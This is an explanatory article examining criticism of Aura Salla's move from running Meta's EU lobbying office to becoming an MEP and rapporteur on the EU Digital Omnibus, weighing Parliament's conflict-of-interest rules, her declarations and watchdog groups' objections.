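# Criticism of Aura Salla's move from Meta lobbyist to Member of the European Parliament

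## Salla's career before 2024 and the conflict-of-interest rules for MEPs

Aura Salla is a Finnish politician who used to run the EU lobbying office of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. She has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since July 2024. In February 2026 she became rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the EU's data protection law. A rapporteur is the MEP who drafts a committee's position on a bill and leads the negotiations on it. According to The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*, calls to take the file away from her grew within weeks, amid accusations of a conflict of interest. In Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026), Salla denied any bias and pointed to the transparency declarations she had filed. The merit of the accusation depends partly on her career and partly on how Parliament's rules define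 a conflict of interest.

### Career

Salla first worked as a speechwriter and political adviser in the Finnish Parliament and then at a consultancy, Recommended Finland, where she specialised in public affairs and EU communications, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. She ran for the European Parliament in 2014 and 2019 without winning a seat. From 2014 to 2020 she worked for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes its laws. She started there in the private office of Jyrki Katainen, the Finnish vice-president responsible for jobs and growth. In 2016 she moved to the Commission's in-house think tank, where, according to Bruegel's *Aura Salla*, she advised on foreign policy and communications.

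In May 2020 she joined Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following year, as Public Policy Director and Head of EU Affairs. Bruegel describes her job as overseeing the company's dealings with the European institutions and member states on EU policy. Two large laws dominated those years, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the biggest platforms may use their market power, and the Digital Services Act, which sets out what platforms must do about illegal content and other risks. The Commission proposed both in December 2020 and both entered into force in November 2022, so the whole negotiation took place while she was at the company. Armangau and Vasques wrote in *Private and public office*, a Euronews article, that she represented Meta's interests during those talks and became the face of Facebook in Brussels.

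Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP who negotiated on the rules and later criticised Salla's move, described the lobbying by Meta and its rivals as "extremely intense" (Carpenter, 2021, *Big Tech tries to soften the blow of Europe's looming crackdown*). Nick Clegg, then Meta's vice-president of global affairs, had invited her to dinner. Salla was less senior than Clegg, but Politico thought her influential enough to rank her, a lobbyist, eighth among the "rulemakers" in its 2021 ranking of people in European technology.

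Salla's opponents make a fuller claim about her role. In an open letter published in *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), Transparency International EU and six other watchdog groups state that Salla was responsible for Meta's whole lobbying team and lobbied the EU extensively on privacy rules, the subject of the bill she now handles.

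She left Meta in April 2023, when Helsinki voters elected her to the Finnish Parliament for the centre-right National Coalition Party. For about six months of that term, she also represented Finland in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), where she sat on the legal affairs committee, according to PACE's *Ms Aura Salla*. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. She won her seat in the European Parliament in June 2024 and, according to Parltrack's *Aura Salla*, took it up on 16 July.

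Salla spent about fifteen months in a national legislature between leaving Meta and entering the European Parliament. Her appointment to the Digital Omnibus came 34 months after she left the company. Time reduces some conflict-of-interest concerns more than others. A former employee is no longer paid by the company, and their knowledge of its current plans becomes outdated. Relationships with former colleagues may last much longer, and the signatories of the open letter say that many of Salla's former colleagues still lobby MEPs.

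### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the companies that its decisions affect. Most of the debate concerns companies hiring former officials for their knowledge and contacts. In 2022, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, looked up the earlier jobs of everyone who held or had ever held a European Parliament access pass for Meta or Google. They took the names from LobbyFacts, a database of EU lobbying, as listed on 8 September 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The revolving door* reports that 71% of Meta's lobbyists and 79% of Google's had worked for a governmental body at EU or national level. In 13 cases, the person had made the move within two years.

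The count is broad because it includes anyone who had spent at least two months in a governmental post, even as an intern, and gives a job in a national ministry the same weight as one in the Commission. The percentages are also based on small numbers, since Meta held only about six passes at a time in most of the later years and never more than ten in the period described. The count is good evidence that Meta's lobbyists in Brussels commonly had a background in government, but it cannot show how many of them had held any power there.

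Salla's first move, from the Commission to Facebook in 2020, fits that pattern, and Corporate Europe Observatory used her as its example. The group objected that she started at the company within three months, while the authorisation that the Commission requires of departing staff was still pending. The Commission granted it a month later, according to the group, which found the approval "particularly incomprehensible" because her work at the Commission had covered disinformation and election interference, both sensitive subjects for Facebook.

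Her second move went the other way, from a company to a legislature, so the count does not apply to it. Such moves raise the concern that a legislator may favour a former employer or give its lobbyists easier access. A reasonable defence is that legislators who have worked in an industry know how it operates, and that people change jobs more often than they used to. Adam Chalmers, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, told Armangau and Vasques that "90% of revolving doors is quite harmless and boring". That was an impression given in an interview, but it is a fair warning against treating the move itself as proof of anything.

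### What counts as a conflict of interest

The integrity rules for MEPs are in a Code of Conduct annexed to Parliament's Rules of Procedure. MEPs rewrote much of the code in September 2023, after the Qatargate corruption scandal, and the new text took effect on 1 November that year, before Salla became an MEP. The European Parliament's *About rules for Members* gives 2023 as the year of the last revision, and the wording is in its *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024).

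Under Article 3, an MEP has a conflict of interest when family, emotional life, an economic interest or "any other direct or indirect private interest" may improperly influence how she exercises her mandate. A benefit she shares with the general public or another broad group of people does not count. For example, taking the train does not create a conflict for an MEP who votes for stronger rights for rail passengers.

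This definition does not mention former employment, and much of the argument over Salla stems from that omission. The wording allows two readings. On a narrow reading, a former job creates a conflict only if the MEP still has an interest from it, such as shares, deferred pay or a promise of re-employment. A broad reading would also count loyalty to old colleagues, or the hope of working in the industry again, as an indirect private interest. An MEP who is unsure can ask Parliament's Advisory Committee on the Conduct of Members for confidential guidance. The committee must give it within 30 days, and the MEP may then rely on it.

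The 2023 revision also changed what a prospective rapporteur has to disclose. The old text required disclosure of any "actual or potential" conflict, unless it was already evident from the MEP's declaration of financial interests. The new text dropped the word "potential", so an MEP can now argue that a merely potential conflict need not be disclosed, although the definition of a conflict still covers influence that "may" occur. For rapporteurs, the new text also dropped the exception, so they must disclose a conflict even if it is already evident from another declaration.

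### The two declarations

Every MEP files a declaration of private interests at the start of the term, and Parliament publishes it. Without it an MEP cannot become a rapporteur at all. The MEP must list:

- jobs from the three years before taking office, and seats on boards or committees in the same period;
- paid outside work, once it brings in more than €5,000 gross a year in total;
- current seats on boards and committees, and other relevant outside activities;
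- certain holdings in companies or partnerships;
- outside support for political activities, with the name of whoever gives it;
- any other private interest, in the sense of Article 3, that might influence the MEP's work.

For Salla, the three years began in July 2021. They covered her last 21 months at Meta, which she therefore had to list, but not her years at the Commission.

An MEP must declare any shareholding that has "potential public policy implications" or gives the MEP significant influence over the company. There is no minimum value, so a stake too small to influence the company must still be declared if it has such implications. The Code does not define "potential public policy implications", so the MEP makes the first judgement about whether a holding qualifies. MEPs must report changes by the end of the following month. They also file a separate statement of all their assets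 and liabilities, but only the relevant authorities may see it. In practice, the public learns of an MEP's shares from Parliament only if the MEP decides that they meet the conditions for declaration.

The second form, the declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest, covers one file at a time. Salla submitted hers for the Digital Omnibus on 12 February 2026 (Salla, 2026, *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest*). It contains only her name, the committee, the bill number, a commitment to comply with Article 3, and a choice between stating that the MEP is or is not aware of having a conflict of interest on the file. It has no entry for former employers.

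An MEP who chooses the second statement must describe the conflict. The committee may still appoint the MEP, by a majority of the votes cast, if it decides that the conflict does not prevent the MEP from working in the public interest. (For a shadow rapporteur, who follows the bill on behalf of another political group, that group decides, and the committee can overrule it only by a two-thirds majority.) Salla could therefore have declared a conflict and still been appointed, if the committee had voted for it. Armangau and Vasques wrote that committees analyse the declarations of would-be rapporteurs, but Article 3 requires a decision only when an MEP declares a conflict. It provides for no vote and no check of the answer when an MEP declares none.

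Once the work begins, all MEPs must also publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, including those their assistants attend for them. Rapporteurs must also list in an annex to their report the people and organisations that gave them input.

### Complaints and penalties

Anyone can report a suspected breach directly to the Advisory Committee. The President of the Parliament appoints its eight members, all MEPs, taking into account their experience and the need for political and gender balance. The President must also refer a case to the committee if there is reason to believe that an MEP has broken the Code. The committee examines the facts, may hear the MEP, and makes a recommendation to the President, who invites the MEP to comment in writing before deciding.

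Penalties start with a reprimand. The President can also withhold an MEP's daily allowance for two to sixty days, at most €21,540 at the 2026 rate of €359 a day, or suspend the MEP from parliamentary activities for the same range of days. A suspended MEP can still vote in plenary. The limits on both penalties can double for a repeat offence. The President may also propose that the MEP lose an office held in Parliament. MEPs can appeal penalties internally.

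The procedure for a faulty declaration of private interests is more lenient. The President asks the MEP for clarification, consults the committee if the answer is unsatisfactory, and can then order a correction within 15 days. An MEP who ignores the order faces a penalty. An MEP who corrects an omission when asked may therefore avoid any adverse finding, but the President must refer severe or repeated failures to disclose to the committee as possible breaches in their own right.

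Transparency International EU, one of the groups that want Salla off the file, has little faith in this enforcement system. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *Enforcement set up by MEPs, for MEPs*, complained that the committee has no real capacity to investigate and no outside members. By then the organisation had waited a year for news of a complaint about Stefan Köhler, an EPP member who works on farm legislation and is also regional president of a farmers' association. It had also heard nothing about a complaint against Jörgen Warborn, the rapporteur on an earlier omnibus bill, who presides over SME Europe, a lobby group for small businesses. Warborn had declared that he had no conflict, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2025), in *Ten civil society organisations submit conflict-of-interest complaint on leading Omnibus MEP*. The lack of news doesn't show whether either complaint has merit.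 Both concern posts that the MEPs held while legislating, so a conflict is easier to argue under Article 3 than it is for Salla's job at Meta, which ended in 2023.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars someone who leaves a post from certain related work for a set time. The Code has no such period for people entering Parliament, but it bars former MEPs from lobbying Parliament for six months after their mandate ends. Armangau and Vasques report that the ban lasts two years for former commissioners and three for a former Commission president. No rule of Parliament required Salla to wait before she sat on a committee or took on a bill that affects Meta.

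Geese called in 2024 for a serious cooling-off period for jobs with a high risk of conflict. Such a rule could hardly bar newly elected MEPs from Parliament, since voters chose them, but it could keep them off particular committees or files. A two-year period starting in April 2023 would have covered Salla's first committee seats but ended ten months before the Digital Omnibus appointment. A three-year period would have blocked that appointment, with about two months left to run.

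In October 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution on the EU's planned anti-corruption strategy that called in general terms for tougher safeguards on conflicts of interest and revolving doors, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs demand tougher anti-corruption rules as organised crime exploits gaps*. Parliament has been less eager about its own supervision. Eight EU institutions, including Parliament, had agreed to set up a joint ethics body with five independent experts to write common minimum standards of conduct. In May 2025 MEPs voted down the internal rules Parliament needed to take part, according to Euronews' *European Parliament blocks new EU transparency rules* (2025). The body had still not met by 20 November 2026, according to Alemanno (2026), who blames the EPP, Salla's group, and three groups to its right in the commentary *The EU Ethics Body is the next victim of Europe’s New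 Right*.

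## The first criticism, from the 2024 election to the 2025 share sale

Salla was one of two former Meta employees who won seats in the European Parliament in June 2024. The other was Dóra Dávid, a Hungarian lawyer. Early criticism of Salla focused on her committee work, because committees do most of Parliament's detailed work on bills.

### Committee seats

On 19 July 2024, Salla became a full member of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON) and a substitute on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), according to Parltrack. Substitutes can attend and speak at meetings but vote only when a full member is absent. By late December, the EPP Group's page on Salla listed her as a full member of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) instead of ECON. She was still a substitute on IMCO.

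Parltrack still listed her on ECON after she revised her declaration of private interests on 25 September, so she probably changed committees in the last three months of 2024. Neither listing gives a reason for the change. She later also became a substitute on the budget committee. She still held that seat and her full seat on ITRE in autumn 2026, according to the European Parliament's guide to the Finnish MEPs, *Euroopan parlamentin suomalaisjäsenet 2024-2029* (2026).

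| Committee | Salla's seat | Technology law it handles |
|---|---|---|
| ECON | Full member from July 2024 until late 2024 | Competition policy; rules on crypto-assets and on the digital security of banks |
| IMCO | Substitute from July 2024 | Digital Services Act, Digital Markets Act and, jointly with the civil liberties committee, the AI Act |
| ITRE | Full member by late December 2024 | Data Act, Data Governance Act and the main cybersecurity laws |

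Changing committees gave Salla a regular vote on data and cybersecurity law and put her on the committee that later appointed her rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus. But the Commission proposed that bill only in November 2025, about a year after she changed committees, so the change is poor evidence that she was positioning herself for it.

### The exchange in Euronews

Alexandra Geese, the German Green who had negotiated on the Digital Services Act while Salla represented Meta, made the clearest early objection. In August 2024 she told Armangau and Vasques that when Salla "decides to serve on the Committee competent for big tech regulation", she wondered whether Salla would serve European citizens or her former employer. Geese meant IMCO, where Salla was only a substitute. The description would fit Salla's full seat on ITRE somewhat better, but Salla did not have that seat yet.

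Geese was expressing a doubt about the future, since Salla had been an MEP for only a few weeks and had almost no record to judge. Geese also argued that technology companies can pay far more than MEPs and civil servants earn. By that argument, an MEP who hopes for another well-paid job in the industry may avoid upsetting it, even if she no longer has a financial tie to any particular company. Whether that hope counts as a private interest depends on how broadly one reads the Code of Conduct.

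Salla replied that working in both the private and public sectors was "completely normal and should be encouraged", and that civil servants who know the private sector can improve lawmaking. This is a fair answer to general objections to such moves, but it does not address Geese's narrower point about a former Meta lobbyist sitting on a committee that regulates Meta. Parliament could draw on Salla's experience by hearing her as a witness or assigning her to other files.

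Geese named Salla alongside Dávid and Nicholas Banasevic, a former Commission competition official who had just become a head of competition and regulation at Microsoft. Banasevic had moved in the opposite direction to Salla. A Commission spokesperson told Armangau and Vasques that former staff may never work on legal cases they handled at the Commission and may not disclose confidential information from their time there. Parliament has no equivalent restriction on new MEPs amending laws they once lobbied on.

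### Dóra Dávid's case

When the two were elected, Dávid had worked at Meta more recently than Salla, but in a less political job. She began as a competition lawyer and later worked for non-governmental organisations and at Hungary's mission to the United Nations. She joined eBay as a legal counsellor in 2020 and took a similar post at Meta in 2023, around the time Salla left. She told Armangau and Vasques that she had not dreamt of going into politics until a few months earlier. She became a candidate for Tisza, Péter Magyar's party, through an open competition, and joined IMCO after the election. Like Salla, she belongs to the EPP.

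She denied having a conflict of interest, saying that she had left Meta and "cut all financial ties" with it. Her declaration of interests recorded that she had sold her Meta shares. The sale removed the most obvious financial interest that a former employee of a listed company is likely to have, and declaring it let the public check part of her answer. It did not remove any loyalty to old colleagues or hope of returning to the industry, and Geese included her in the same criticism as Salla.

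Salla also told WIRED, for a profile published in November 2024, that she had no ties to Meta and owned none of its stock. If so, the two women's financial positions in relation to the company were similar. They differed more in their work there, since Salla had run Meta's lobbying of the institution she was joining.

### Agreement with Meta and influence by Meta

Salla set out her priorities for the new term in a social media post on 17 July 2024, which the newsletter Finland Insider (2024) reprinted. Her main priority was Europe's competitiveness, along with a stronger and more resilient economy and "a real European single market". Meta could support all of this, because a company that operates in all 27 member states gains when they apply the same rules, and it would often prefer those rules to be lighter. A Finnish machinery exporter could support it too, and competitiveness is a standard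 theme of the centre-right, so it is hard to tell much from goals this general about whose interests an MEP is serving.

More specific agreement would be better evidence, though it would still need explaining. Suppose an MEP who used to work for Meta wants the same change to privacy law as the company. She would vote the same way whether she adopted that view while working there, held it beforehand (which could be one reason Meta hired her), or is simply following her party.

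Salla told WIRED that her views predate her job at Meta. Her statements from the 2014 and 2019 European campaigns could show whether she already favoured lighter technology rules. A change of position after May 2020 would be more revealing than continuity, as would a pattern of breaking with the EPP only where Meta stood to gain, or amendments that repeated the company's wording.

Even proof that Salla held her views before she joined Meta would answer only part of the criticism. It would suggest that Meta had not changed her mind, but it would not rule out that Meta's lobbyists get easier access to her than others do. An MEP with sincere, long-held views may still hear more often from people she used to manage, and listen to them more sympathetically.

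Supporting a policy that helps a former employer is also not in itself a conflict of interest. If Salla sincerely believes that Europe over-regulates technology, voters and other MEPs can oppose her on the merits, but a case under the Code requires evidence of a private interest.

### The meetings with Meta

In a letter that Engelbrecht-Bogdanov published in February 2026, watchdog groups state that Salla met Meta "on several instances", including lobby meetings in September 2024 and January 2025. Those two meetings took place about 17 and 21 months after she left the company. By January 2025 she was a full member of ITRE.

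The groups cite the two meetings as evidence of close ties that Meta could exploit. They do not accuse her of hiding either meeting, and no rule forbids an MEP to meet a former employer. Two meetings are weak evidence of close ties, because Meta spends more than €10 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, by the groups' own figure, and would probably contact any MEP who works on technology law. A better test would compare how often Salla met Meta with how often other MEPs on the same committees did, and with how often she met the company's critics.

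The timing also limits the meetings' value as evidence about the Digital Omnibus. The January meeting took place ten months before the Commission proposed the bill and 13 months before Salla became its rapporteur. Meta could still have used either meeting to discuss the laws the bill would later amend, but the groups do not say what the participants talked about.

### The defence shares

The most serious disclosure question from this period concerns shares in a defence company, not Meta. According to the watchdogs' letter, Salla sold the shares in April 2025 after the investigative news site Follow the Money had reported on them. The groups state that she had never listed them in her declaration of private interests. The PDF version of the letter, *Call to withdraw Aura Salla's appointment as rapporteur of the Digital Omnibus* (2026), links to a copy of a Follow the Money article archived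 on 1 April 2025, so the story was public by then. The groups do not name the company or say how much the shares were worth or when she bought them.

They criticise both the missing entry in the declaration and what they call the "troubling conflict of interest" of owning such shares while discussing a major increase in subsidies for the sector. These are separate problems, because an MEP could fully disclose a holding and still have a conflict of interest.

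Salla may have judged that her shares had no "potential public policy implications", the Code's undefined test for declaring them. That would be hard to defend for shares in a defence company in early 2025, because governments are the main customers for military equipment and the EU was preparing to spend more on it. If the groups are right that she never declared the shares, she probably should have. That is a judgement about the Code's wording, not a finding by Parliament. The groups wrote that they knew of no official investigation or assessment.

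The conflict itself is harder to assess, because it depends on which files she worked on while she owned the shares. ITRE handles money for the defence industry. On 22 April 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the EU budget to encourage defence investment, and the committee later backed them by 63 votes to five, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back measures to boost EU support for security and defence investments*. That vote came after the reported sale, so it is not evidence that Salla voted on defence money while she had a stake in the industry. The groups' charge concerns earlier discussions, which they do not identify.

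Selling the shares ended any interest she had in the company. If she had earlier failed to declare them, the sale did not correct that. The sale also does not prove that she accepted the criticism, since a politician may sell shares to end a damaging story.

The groups cite the shares as part of "a repeated history of obscuring potential conflicts of interest". That wording is stronger than their evidence from these years supports, because the shares are their only example from before 2026 and an omission does not by itself show an intention to hide anything. The episode does have some bearing on the argument about Meta, because Parliament relies on MEPs to decide which of their interests to declare. Margarida Silva, a researcher at SOMO, a Dutch group that later signed the letter, told Armangau and Vasques in 2024 that MEPs do not always fully respect their duty to report conflicts. If Salla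 left out a holding she should have listed, that is a reason to check her later declarations more closely.

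## The Digital Omnibus appointment and the call to withdraw it, February 2026

Critics in 2024 focused on what Salla might do with a committee seat. In February 2026 she took a leading role on a bill that would change the privacy rules Meta must follow.

### What the bill would change

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Much of it would reorganise existing law. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, it would merge several sets of data rules into the Data Act, repeal a regulation on how online platforms treat the businesses that use them, and create a single point for reporting cybersecurity and data incidents. The more disputed parts would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the ePrivacy Directive, which covers cookies.

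Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for anything it does with personal data. Another basis, "legitimate interest", lets a company use data without asking, unless the rights and interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. The bill would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI models under certain conditions. Meta holds years of its users' posts and photos and develops its own models, so it has an obvious use for this change. It would probably get much less data if it had to ask each user for consent.

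The bill would also narrow the definition of personal data. Pseudonymised data replaces names with codes that someone with the key can trace back to individuals. It would no longer count as personal for an organisation that has no means of identifying those individuals. Meta knows who its own users are, so the change would matter to it mainly for coded data that it receives from other companies or passes on to them.

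The rules on cookies would move into the GDPR. Consent would remain the main condition for access to data on someone's device, but more uses would be exempt. Users could give consent with one click for six months, or save their preferences once in their browser. Meta tracks people's activity on other companies' websites to target advertising. More exemptions might make that easier, but a browser setting that refused tracking everywhere would make it harder.

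Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* records that the two groups concluded the companies had shaped the proposals. The overlap shows that the industry got much of what it had asked for. It is weaker evidence that lobbying was the reason, since the Commission may have agreed with the companies for reasons of its own. It is not evidence about Salla, who had no formal role when the Commission wrote the text. But it does affect how to judge her later work, because a rapporteur who wanted to help Meta might be able to do so just by defending the Commission's version.

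A companion bill from the same package, which delays parts of the AI Act, is easy to confuse with Salla's. It went through IMCO and the civil liberties committee (LIBE). The rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). Parliament gave it final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Brussels Times listed the delay among the effects of the reform Salla was leading, which made her role look wider than it was. Her bill does include the provisions on training AI with personal data, because they amend the GDPR.

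### How Salla became rapporteur

ITRE and LIBE are jointly responsible for the Digital Omnibus. LIBE chose Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, as its rapporteur. ITRE gave its rapporteur post to the EPP, which had not yet picked anyone when Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* listed the MEPs in charge of the year's main technology bills. The EPP then chose Salla.

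Under Parliament's rules, committees that share a bill in this way vote together on a single draft report, which their rapporteurs write jointly. Salla shares this work with Kaljurand, so The Brussels Times overstated her role when it wrote that she would in essence lead the negotiations on behalf of all MEPs. Members of both committees can amend the draft. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sets out that Parliament must then agree the law with the Council, which represents the national governments and has an equal say. Salla cannot decide Parliament's position alone, but she has far more influence than an ordinary committee member because she helps to write the first draft and work out the compromises.

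The watchdog groups say news of her appointment came out on 11 February. She submitted her declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest at 11:45 the next morning, and Table.Media's *Aura Salla is named rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus* (2026) appeared on 13 February. Article 3 of the Code of Conduct requires the declaration from an MEP "who is proposed as a rapporteur", so it should come before the appointment. The one-day gap may only mean that her selection became public before the committee had confirmed it. The groups did not object to the timing.

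### The open letter

The letter of 25 February came from Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, BLOOM, Transparency International EU, The Good Lobby, Observatoire des multinationales and SOMO. Most of them work on lobbying or corporate power, while BLOOM is a French environmental association. The seven organisations asked ITRE's coordinators, the MEPs who speak for each political group in the committee, to withdraw the appointment. Agence Europe's *Seven NGOs call for Aura Salla to resign as European Parliament rapporteur* instead presented the letter as a call for her resignation.

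The groups' central objection is that Salla lobbied for Meta on privacy rules and would now oversee the "revision and weakening of those same laws". Nobody disputes that she ran Meta's EU office, a job that almost certainly involved privacy, but the groups do not cite a particular meeting or position paper. The GDPR had applied since 2018, two years before she joined Meta, so she could have lobbied for the company on its enforcement or future but not on its original text. The objection is still the groups' strongest argument, because it needs no assumption about her finances or motives. Parliament's rules allowed the appointment, but the coordinators could reasonably have chosen someone else to handle this bill.

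The groups add that many of her former colleagues still lobby MEPs. This is plausible, since she had left Meta less than three years earlier, but hard to assess because the groups give no names or numbers. They worry that Meta's lobbyists would find it easier to reach her, and they cite her earlier meetings with the company as signs of continuing contact.

The groups also write that regulators had fined Meta seven times in five years for breaking the GDPR, for a total of €2.6 billion. The PDF version, *Call to withdraw Aura Salla’s appointment as rapporteur of the Digital Omnibus*, links to a public database of GDPR fines. Salla worked at Meta for a little over two of those years, but she ran a lobbying office, not the company's data practices, and the groups do not claim that she was responsible for any of the violations. The fines do show how much money Meta can lose under the present rules,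 and so why it would want to change them.

Some of the letter is about events with no direct link to Salla. The groups mention Meta's $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inauguration fund and its calls for opposition to EU technology laws during Trump's second term, all after she had left the company. They also accuse the Commission of rushing the bill and bypassing its own consultation standards, and refer to a recent inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. They argue that Parliament should therefore be especially careful with the bill, which is a reason for any rapporteur to scrutinise it closely. These complaints also show that the groups oppose much of the bill itself, so they would probably have objected to another rapporteur who supported it, though without the argument about Meta.

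In the letter, the groups cite the defence shares as evidence that Salla had obscured possible conflicts of interest before. They then accuse her of doing so again in her declaration on the Digital Omnibus.

### Did Salla have to declare her Meta job as a conflict?

According to the letter, Salla "failed to indicate her previous work at Meta as a potential conflict", which Article 3 required her to do. Her published declaration would have to describe any conflict she had declared. It describes none, so it amounts to a statement that she was not aware of any. Whether that broke the rule depends on whether a job that had ended 34 months earlier gave her a conflict of interest in February 2026.

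Salla told WIRED in 2024 that she had no Meta stock and no ties to the company. If that was still true, she had no obvious economic interest in Meta, and the groups' case depends on the broad reading of Article 3, which also includes less tangible interests such as loyalty to former colleagues.

Another part of the Code gives this broad reading some support. The list of what MEPs must include in their declaration of private interests starts with recent jobs and ends with any private interest "within the meaning of Article 3(1)" that the earlier items do not cover. This wording suggests that the earlier items, including recent jobs, can also be private interests of the kind that creates a conflict. However, the drafters may only have wanted a final item to catch anything they had missed.

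The groups could also rely on the EU General Court's definition of a conflict of interest. Transparency International EU's *Complaint on potential conflict of interest regarding Jörgen Warborn MEP* (2025) quotes a judgment under which a conflict can exist when an interest may, "in the eyes of the public", appear to influence an official's impartiality. Many people would think a former head of Meta's lobbying might be partial on a bill that affects Meta. But the judgment came from a dispute over access to documents about an MEPs' pension scheme, and the court was not interpreting the current Article 3. The quoted test also starts from "the interest identified", so someone must first identify an interest, even if appearances may then be enough to show that it could influence an MEP.

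One argument against a duty to declare is that "interest" ordinarily means a stake that a person has now, and Salla's pay from Meta stopped in 2023. The letter's phrase "potential conflict" is closer to the wording that MEPs dropped in 2023 than to the present rule. A duty to declare every related former job would also require a former farmer to declare a conflict on farm subsidies and a former nurse to declare one on hospital staffing. The Code's exception for benefits shared with a "broad class of persons" would cover many such cases, but it would help Salla less because the concern is her tie to one company.

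The rule also depends on what the MEP knows. Salla had to state whether she was "aware" of a conflict, and an MEP who sincerely reads Article 3 narrowly could answer no. But the Code also requires MEPs to make "every reasonable effort" to detect conflicts, so she could not ignore the issue.

The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, and the groups were too confident when they wrote that Article 3 required her to declare the job. But the broad reading is still arguable, and declaring the job would have been more cautious, since the committee could still have approved her. Neither she nor Parliament has said publicly whether she asked the Advisory Committee for guidance.

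### Replies from Salla and other MEPs

Salla told The Brussels Times that she was "honoured" to be rapporteur and wanted digital rules that were "clear, workable and support Europe's competitiveness" and that continued to protect people's rights. The statement the paper printed does not mention Meta. On the day of the letter, she denied any bias to Table.Media and said she had filed her transparency declarations correctly. Correct declarations would answer the charge that she had hidden something, but they cannot show that she is impartial. The groups also dispute whether she filled in the Digital Omnibus form correctly.

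Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green on ITRE, joined the call to replace Salla. She told The Brussels Times that it was "unacceptable" to put a former Meta lobbyist in charge of rewriting the privacy rules that Meta had fought for years, and described the appointment as "the tech oligarchy writing its own rulebook". Matthieu also criticised Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for dismantling content moderation and siding with Trump, and Elon Musk's platform X for enabling foreign interference in elections. Those complaints have little bearing on Salla, who left Meta 21 months before it announced its retreat from fact-checking in January 2025 and never worked for X.

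Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian centrist and a vice-chair of ITRE, was less hostile. He thought the appointment raised "legitimate questions", but that someone who knew the platforms' strategies from the inside might be better at anticipating and regulating them. "Poachers make the best gamekeepers," he said. Salla's knowledge would help Parliament only if she were willing to use it against Meta's arguments when they were weak, and Verougstraete said it was up to her to show that she was acting in the general interest. He called for "extra vigilance" and expected other MEPs to act as a counterbalance. He was more critical of the EPP, which he said had several times seemed more attentive to big technology companies than to citizens.

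The EPP group declined to comment to the paper on her appointment, as did Wouter Beke, a Belgian EPP member of ITRE. The group may simply not have wanted to prolong the story, but two months earlier it had responded very differently to an accusation against another of its rapporteurs.

### The complaints against Warborn and Vondra

Ten organisations, including Transparency International EU, filed the complaint about Jörgen Warborn, the Swedish EPP member who presides over SME Europe, on 15 December 2025. He was the rapporteur on a bill to reduce companies' sustainability reporting, and SME Europe is listed in the EU's register of lobbyists. The organisations pointed out that he had proposed exempting more companies from some reporting duties than the Commission had proposed. They also cited an SME Europe event in April 2025 whose agenda listed him as the organisation's president for one session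 and as the rapporteur for a session three hours later.

Warborn had listed the post in his declaration of private interests, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus I several NGOs accuse Jörgen Warborn of conflict of interest* (2025). Two days after the complaint, the EPP Group (2025) said that it was "appalled" by the allegations. It described his presidency as honorary and SME Europe as a political organisation that the EPP funds and governs, with no companies among its members. The group also thought the timing was political, because the complaint came days before the bill's final adoption. BLOOM and Transparency International filed a further report on Warborn in early February 2026, according to BLOOM's *#EPPgate*. The article also cited Salla's appointment as a reason to hurry with a parliamentary inquiry into American interference.

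Alexandr Vondra, a Czech MEP from the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists, did not declare his post as honorary chair of a Prague think tank. Its main funders include two defence companies, the Czechoslovak Group and Colt CZ, and Vondra was a shadow rapporteur on two defence bills in which those companies had a stake. According to The Good Lobby (2026), he proposed giving defence projects priority access to funding and exempting them from some environmental transparency rules, and declared no conflict on either bill. Vondra replied that the post was "strictly symbolic" and that he did not need to disclose it. Parliament's press service told Politico that the Code does not distinguish between types of board membership. The Good Lobby filed a complaint on 3 June 2026 jointly with Transparency International EU, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, all of which had signed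 the letter about Salla.

| MEP | Interest at issue | Held while working on the bill? | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jörgen Warborn | President of SME Europe, a registered lobby group | Yes | Formal complaint, December 2025 |
| Alexandr Vondra | Honorary chair of a think tank with funding from defence companies | Yes | Formal complaint, June 2026 |
| Aura Salla | Former head of Meta's EU lobbying | No, the job ended in April 2023 | Open letter to ITRE's coordinators, February 2026 |

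No formal complaint against Salla is publicly known. One could exist, since complainants do not have to announce them, but the groups publicised their complaints about the two men. LobbyControl was still campaigning on her case in March 2026. In a newsletter reprinted in Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Putting US tech companies in their place* (2026), it called her move "a textbook example of lobbying" and said that such changes of sides must stop.

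The groups have not explained why they chose a letter. They may have thought that the coordinators could act faster than the Advisory Committee, which had not updated them about Warborn. They may also have thought that a complaint about a former job would be harder to win. The defence shares would probably have given them a stronger case because, like Vondra's post, they were an interest that the MEP had while in office and, according to the groups, never declared.

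## Her work on the bill and her public statements since March 2026

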